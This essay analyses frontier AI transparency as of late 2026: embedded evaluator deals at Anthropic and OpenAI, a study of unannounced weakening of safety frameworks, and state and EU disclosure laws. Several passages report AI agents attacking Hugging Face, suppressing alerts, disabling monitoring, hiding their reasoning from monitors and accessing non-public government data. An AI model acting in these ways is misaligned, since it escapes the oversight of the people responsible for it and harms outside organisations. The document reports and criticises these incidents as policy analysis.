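In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre Claude a METR* reports that Anthropic's staff can share almost anything with six METR employees except user data, legal information and model architecture details. Anthropic can't forbid publication but can ask for redactions in categories defined beforehand.

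Anthropic's terms for other evaluators are less generous. Reuters reports that the company reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* adds that Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

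On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. The assessors describe narrower terms:

- In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit says that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
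- According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, reports Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That could easily discourage someone who wants to report a problem.
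- METR will assess less than it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote.

Transluce's pilot seems closest to AAL-1, although it also includes documents that Brundage and colleagues list under AAL-2. OpenAI responded to critics by saying that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. In early December, however, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research had complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

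So Anthropic has kept much of its promise with METR, but less of it with other evaluators. OpenAI gives outside evaluators more access than before, but not yet the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reaches a similar conclusion about OpenAI, and welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

Evaluators also need time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers had only six days at OpenAI to investigate, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose findings one researcher described as often wrong or missing key details.

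### Models that nobody has released

Companies usually publish system cards when they release new models, so the public may learn little about models they have not released. In November 2026 Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. The Axios report, summarized in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that testers had sometimes been unable to keep models under control.

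Readers can't question unnamed sources or see the tests, so they have to take these claims on trust too. Neither company's published reply settles whether the claims are accurate. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

If Anthropic is right about that, outsiders have a reason to want internal models checked before anyone decides to release them. METR reported publicly on three unreleased models at Anthropic, even with the redactions. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model at OpenAI, but under its agreement it may not publish any results about that model. Transluce can give the results to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the public must rely on that committee to act if they are alarming.

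## Using published documents to hold developers to account later

A published document can protect people who never read it, because someone else may use it later to hold the developer to account. Dougherty treats answerability and helping people choose as separate reasons for disclosure, and adds that openness helps the public trust medicine.

Dougherty uses a political example to distinguish the two reasons. A candidate for office breaks campaign rules by not declaring a donation from a foundation. His neighbour invites him to dinner, which she would never have done if she had known about the money. The candidate has done wrong, but he isn't trespassing in her house, because campaign rules exist to let the public know who funds its politicians, not to help her choose her guests.

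A developer can inform people without making itself answerable, and vice versa. If it sends every hospital an excellent letter but publishes nothing, the hospitals are informed, but journalists can't compare the letter with what the developer told anyone else. Answerability is therefore best treated as a second duty, owed to the public as a whole, and fulfilling it doesn't reduce what the developer owes to the people it exposes to risk.

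### What a dated record fixes

Suppose the heater company publishes its engineers' report on 3 March and promises to replace any plug that gets hotter than 70°C. If a heater starts a fire in November, the company can't claim it didn't know about the fault, and the owner's lawyer can check whether it replaced the plugs. A statement that the company "takes plug safety seriously" would be much less useful to her, because almost anything the company did afterwards would be consistent with it.

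Public statements are also the evidence outsiders can be most sure of. In a suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the company's public statements. Everything else in the complaint is alleged on "information and belief", the legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes without first-hand knowledge.

Officials can use such statements within weeks. OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two weeks later, in the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state attorneys general complained that the company had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was in fact secure or isolated.

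On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His office alleges that the company had assured the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). Bonta also cites OpenAI's later findings (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

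The assurances record what OpenAI promised. The later reports can't show what the company knew in July, but they may help Bonta argue that the danger continues and that a judge should order changes. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. No court has ruled on any of this.

Published documents are also limited as evidence because the developer chose what to include. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a legal demand for more information about security incidents. In the state's complaint against OpenAI, Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. His office told the Los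 Angeles Times that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). If he is right about the subpoenas, OpenAI has used its published record as a substitute for answering investigators' questions.

### A ban on false statements

California's SB 53 bars a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The ban also covers statements about whether a company has implemented and complied with its own safety framework, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). So if a developer falsely writes that it ran every test its framework requires, the state may be able to act even if no member of the public read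 the statement.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) has a narrow ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. A false statement about how often a model misuses one hospital's passwords would probably fall outside the ban.

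It is also unclear how a court would decide what is misleading. Bonta reportedly sued for public nuisance and for breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Press coverage of the suit mentions no separate claim under SB 53.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk rewards companies for avoiding the subject. SB 53 partly prevents this by making the largest developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. But nobody has to write a frank blog post or answer an interviewer's question about the worst case, and a cautious lawyer would advise against both.

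Bonta's suit relies on other laws, but it gives this worry some support. OpenAI reported in October that its agents had disabled monitoring, and within about six weeks the state cited the report against it. Another developer with a similar finding might now keep it private. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to publish the same kinds of unfavorable facts, so that a candid company would face no more risk than its rivals.

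### Better conduct or weaker promises

People who expect others to see their results may behave better before anyone looks. The Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's *Public Notification Requirements* requires public water systems to deliver a report to their customers by 1 July every year, with data from the previous calendar year. A manager who gets a bad reading in March knows that his customers will receive it by July of the next year. He may fix the problem even if he suspects that most of them will throw the report away. The chemical companies that cut their pollution before anyone had reacted to their figures may have reasoned the same way.

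A frontier developer writes its own safety framework, so if it expects people to hold it to its promises, it can weaken them instead of keeping them.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how easily a reader could notice changes to developers' safety commitments. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

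Eight of the revisions came with an account:

| Revision | Material changes | Identified | Mentioned only in general terms | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
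| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

The accounts left out 30% of the changes entirely. Including the changes they mentioned only in general terms raises the figure to 64% (95% confidence interval: 59% to 69%). xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

Some of this silence is harmless, since 151 of the changes were new commitments. But developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment (130 of 187), compared with 52% of those that strengthened one (28 of 54). For example, one of Google DeepMind's danger thresholds referred to a model "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" AI research compared with its pace in 2020–2024. The company replaced the figure and the dates with "historical rates", and announced that it had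 "sharpened" its thresholds. An outsider would find it much harder to show that a model had crossed the new threshold than to show that research had doubled in speed.

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. So publication alone does not seem to hold developers to their promises, though nobody knows what they would have done if the frameworks had been private. A developer may also have a good reason to drop a commitment, such as learning that a test doesn't work.

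These figures are fairly rough. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and language models did all the independent checks. On a sample, two models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account had identified a change or only mentioned it in general terms. They agreed with Zhu much more closely about which changes the accounts had left out, so the 30% is more reliable than the 64%. Zhu has no comparison with other industries. Zhu also makes no claim about motives, since the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

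Silent changes would affect a court less than a hospital or a journalist, because lawyers can compare the old and new versions if the old one is still available. Anthropic has a separate document on legal compliance whose changelog describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changelog. Developers also replaced nine files without giving them a new version number, and two of these replacements made material changes.

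California requires a developer to justify a material change to its framework, but a justification can be true without listing what changed. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, and thinks a marked-up copy of the old text would be enough. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Until the law requires such a list, anyone who might need a framework later should save a dated copy on the day it is published.

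### When the record comes too late

A complete record that arrives after the danger has passed doesn't help people protect themselves. Bonta alleges in his November complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Suppose an Australian whose details were on one of those sites first heard of this from the complaint. She could still demand an explanation or compensation. But a warning in June might have led her to change a password or watch her bank account, and five months later it might be too late for either to help. The firms with carelessly stored passwords were in a similar position during the seven weeks before Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins.

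A developer that reports late may therefore satisfy its duty to be answerable while breaching its duty to inform. It should still publish the report, because other people can learn from the incident and a court may need the facts, but it can't count the report as a warning to anyone already harmed.

Holding a developer to account later is more useful when someone can repair the harm. Money can compensate a company for the cost of cleaning up after a break-in, for example. Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it return money and give up profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of these episodes as one violation each, the penalties would come to $200,000 per defendant. The court could count them differently, and the profits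 OpenAI would have to give up could be much larger.

Holding a developer to account can't do much after a catastrophe. If a model helped someone release a deadly virus, lawyers could use the developer's framework to show which promise the company had broken, but the company couldn't pay out more than it owns, and the victims would still be dead. Fear of such a lawsuit might make the developer more careful beforehand, but it would have little effect on managers who think a catastrophe is very unlikely, or who expect one to ruin the company whether or not anybody sues.

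For irreversible harms, the most useful promises are those that outsiders can see a developer breaking before anyone is hurt. One example is "We will publish the outside testers' results at least ten days before release." If the developer announces a release for Friday and has published no results, a regulator with the power to stop the release still has time to do so. "We will not release a model that could cause a catastrophe" is much less useful, because the catastrophe might be the first clear evidence that the developer had broken the promise.

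## What frontier AI transparency laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to publish documents about their models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose main duties start in January 2028. The European Union's AI Act covers the same companies if they offer their models in Europe. All four laws make some information available, but a few words in each determine whether developers must also make it usable.

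### Three laws with much the same text

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat long passages of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) almost word for word. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Europe's threshold is 10^25 operations (DLA Piper, 2025), so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 would face Europe's stricter duties and none of the American ones.

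The three states also share a definition of catastrophic risk, and large developers must summarize only their assessments of that risk. A developer can therefore comply without mentioning that its model misuses a hospital's passwords, unless the misuse poses a catastrophic risk.

The laws' wording on safety frameworks differs slightly. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, such as danger thresholds and cybersecurity, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. An earlier version of California's bill was stricter, requiring developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to bill summaries reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Extra detail makes a developer more answerable, but it won't help readers, such as a nurse, who couldn't follow the shorter version.

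### What "clearly and conspicuously" means

In all three states, developers must "clearly and conspicuously publish" their documents on their websites. Because the adverbs describe the act of publishing, the phrase most naturally means that visitors must be able to find the documents. A prominent link to an unreadable 300-page file would probably comply. Developers may also put the required summaries inside a larger document, such as a system card, and the laws don't specify where the summaries should appear, how long they should be or who should be able to understand them.

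Suppose a developer can't rule out that its model would help a novice make a virus. On page 180 of the system card, it writes, "Evaluations did not permit exclusion of the novice-uplift threshold for biological agents." That sentence would worry a virologist who read that far, but almost no one else would notice it. The developer has still met the law's requirement to publish a summary of its assessment results before release.

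A lawyer could argue for a more demanding reading of California's act. In its opening findings, legislators hope for "increased awareness" of what frontier AI can do and see a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks". They also tell courts to interpret the act "liberally" to serve its purposes. The lawyer could argue that a disclosure people can't understand doesn't serve the purpose of alerting them.

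I think this argument would probably fail, because the legislators asked for clarity elsewhere in the same act and could have asked for it in what the public is told. The confidential incident reports must contain "a short and plain statement". Developers must also give their safety staff a "clear notice" of their rights as whistleblowers, which they can do by sending the notice every year and making sure that each staff member has "received and acknowledged" it. Staff can acknowledge a notice without understanding it, but the act doesn't require even acknowledgment from the public.

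California's law lists public awareness among its aims, but it requires developers only to make information available. The laws in all three states add to developers' duties under other laws without replacing any of them, so a developer that has complied with SB 53 could still lose a lawsuit for failing to warn a customer.

### Europe sends more to the regulator

Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must also give companies that build products on their models enough documentation to gain "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. This requirement to support understanding covers only those companies. It helps a company that sells rostering software to a hospital, for example, but not the hospital's patients.

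The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a detailed report on each model that could pose systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce those risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

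A European regulator can therefore learn more about a model than a Californian one, though the European public may learn less than the Californian public. This arrangement is defensible if the regulator acts on what it reads, since it has expert staff and can restrict a model. But it is a weak way to inform people, because it depends on expert readers and the AI Office has no duty to explain a particular model's dangers to the people exposed to them.

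### The same questions for each law

| Question | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the documents? | Anyone who visits the website; a state emergency office gets incident reports | Anyone who visits the website; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets incident reports | Anyone who visits the website; an emergency agency and the attorney general get incident reports | Mainly the AI Office and companies building on the model |
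| Does the public see everything? | No; incident reports and assessments of internal use are confidential | No; same exceptions | No; same exceptions, and part of the audit report may be redacted | No; at most, summaries of safety reports |
| What can developers redact? | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same, but auditors see the originals | Commercially sensitive details, and anything that would weaken safeguards |
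| Must there be a summary or plain language? | Summaries, with no rule on wording | Same | Summaries that software can read | Summaries in some cases; companies building on the model must be able to understand it |
| Must anyone test comprehension? | No | No | No | No |
| Who verifies the claims? | No outside audit required | No outside audit required | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The AI Office; the Code also calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
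| How soon must developers report incidents? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |

Only the comprehension row has the same answer in every column. Drug companies already test whether readers understand their leaflets, so such testing would not have been new to legislators.

The deadlines for reporting incidents start at different points. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer could argue that it hadn't discovered one while it was still investigating. All three states require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

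These deadlines are for reporting to officials. If a developer discovered a critical safety incident on 1 March 2028, it would have to notify regulators in New York and Illinois by 4 March and in California by 16 March. California's next anonymized yearly report would be due in January 2029. None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the people at risk, even during those first 24 hours. An authority might warn them but isn't required to.

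### Laws that do require intelligibility

European data protection law shows that legislators can require more. Article 12 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to explain what they do with people's data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". Article 34 normally requires a hospital to tell patients directly, also in clear and plain language, if a leak of its records is likely to put them at high risk.

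Regulators can enforce a rule that disclosures be understandable to the people who receive them. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined TikTok €750,000 because the privacy information it gave Dutch users, many of them young children, was in English. Publishing that information might have been enough to comply with a rule like California's.

The AI Act has a similar rule in Article 13, but it covers "high-risk" systems rather than frontier models as such. These include some systems used in hiring, education and medicine. Once Article 13 applies, they must come with instructions that are "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", the organizations that use them. Software that assigns nurses to tasks based on their past behavior could well count as high-risk, while software that only fits shifts into a calendar probably wouldn't. Even if the same frontier model powered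 both, a hospital's right to instructions it can understand would depend on which product it bought.

Many privacy policies written under the GDPR are still long and unread, and in Ben-Shahar and Chilton's experiment even a well-written one did little for readers. European regulators suggest in their guidance that companies test their notices on panels of users, but they don't require it. A company can sincerely believe that its own notice is intelligible when it isn't, so an AI transparency law would need both to state that the audience must be able to understand the document and to require evidence that it can.

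### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of California's bill would also have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work as intended.

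From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. A consulting firm that runs a joint business with the developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic, might therefore not qualify. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require her to read them on its premises and take no notes away. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and "a high-level summary of the audit findings".

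The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the section of the law on frameworks and transparency reports. That section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so she may have to check some of the developer's claims about its models as well as its paperwork. If she read the sentence on page 180 about the novice-uplift threshold, she could ask whether it was true and published on time, but she would have no reason to ask whether anyone understood it.

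A compliance audit is also only as demanding as the promises it covers. A developer that has promised only to "consider appropriate testing" almost can't fail, unlike one that has promised to run a particular test before every release. Developers already weaken their frameworks more often than they strengthen them, and annual audits would give them another reason to weaken them. Illinois partly guards against this by requiring auditors to assess a developer's internal controls in detail, but they don't have to judge whether its danger thresholds are sensible.

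Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general see less than the auditor does. They receive the redacted report, and if they ask for access to the auditor's report, the developer can still make the redactions the law permits. State officials who want to know what was redacted may have to rely on the auditor's judgment, much as the public has to rely on METR's.

### Whether a narrow law is a good first step

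Defenders of SB 53 can reply that its aims were limited. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it as a "blueprint" for other places while the country had no comprehensive federal policy, according to IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, described it as "commonsense guardrails" that help people understand and reduce risk. Legislators often start with something that can pass, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency.

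The best argument for this view is that voluntary publication was uneven. California's legislators found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. A law that makes developers publish a framework is useful because it gives others a document to translate, summarize or audit.

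Other states' later actions give this defence some support. Illinois kept California's text and added audits less than a year later. New York's record is more mixed, because it started with a stronger law and the California blueprint helped to weaken it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the March 2026 amendment left the core transparency duties largely intact but brought the act closer to California's. The amendment narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

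Neither state improved matters for ordinary readers, for whom no state has yet required a readable summary. The only new rule on format is in Illinois, where developers must provide their summaries in a "machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". This could help people indirectly if, for example, a researcher collected and compared the summaries automatically, or a hospital used its own software to check them for a particular danger. However, the law doesn't specify the fields, so two developers could supply machine-readable files containing different information.

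Critics could therefore fairly complain that these laws will make disclosure routine. A developer that must summarize the same kinds of assessment for every release, for no particular reader, can reuse most of its previous text. Stanford Law School's analysis also questioned whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk. California's legislators partly agree, writing in their findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The act requires developers to comply with the frameworks they write but lets them decide how much care to promise.

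As first steps, these laws should also be judged by whether they can be extended. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of who and what the law covers. New York's approach is more flexible because its new office may consider further publication requirements if it decides that they would promote "safety and transparency". The office could probably use this power to require a one-page public summary, tested on readers, without new legislation.

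### What Congress might change

Whether New York can use that power depends partly on Congress, which has considered several bills that would override state laws on frontier AI, though none had become law by early December 2026. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft that a safety group thought did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state laws but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. People who think disclosure is the wrong tool for catastrophic risk might accept losing state laws in exchange for those provisions, because a regulator that can stop a release protects even people who don't read disclosures.

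The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, deals with disclosure more directly. Section 9(b) of the act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A rule that developers must test their summaries on readers would very likely count as such an obligation. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make the section a federal minimum, so states could keep more protective laws. She has not yet released the full text.

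Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group in that headline, wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he warned at a panel on 1 December that differing state rules are complicated and can fall hardest on small businesses. This concern applies less to frontier transparency laws than to most AI rules, because the three state laws share most of their text and put their heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Those companies can usually comply with all three by meeting the shortest deadline and hiring the auditor Illinois requires.

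Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argued on the same panel that states must be able to respond as the technology changes. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of a proposed freeze on state laws. His own transparency bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It failed this year after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill.

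Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues, in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), think states may still move faster than Congress. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If Congress sets only a minimum standard, New York could still require summaries that ordinary people can understand. If it passes the original Section 9(b) instead, states might have no power to act even if they learned that nobody understood their developers' reports.
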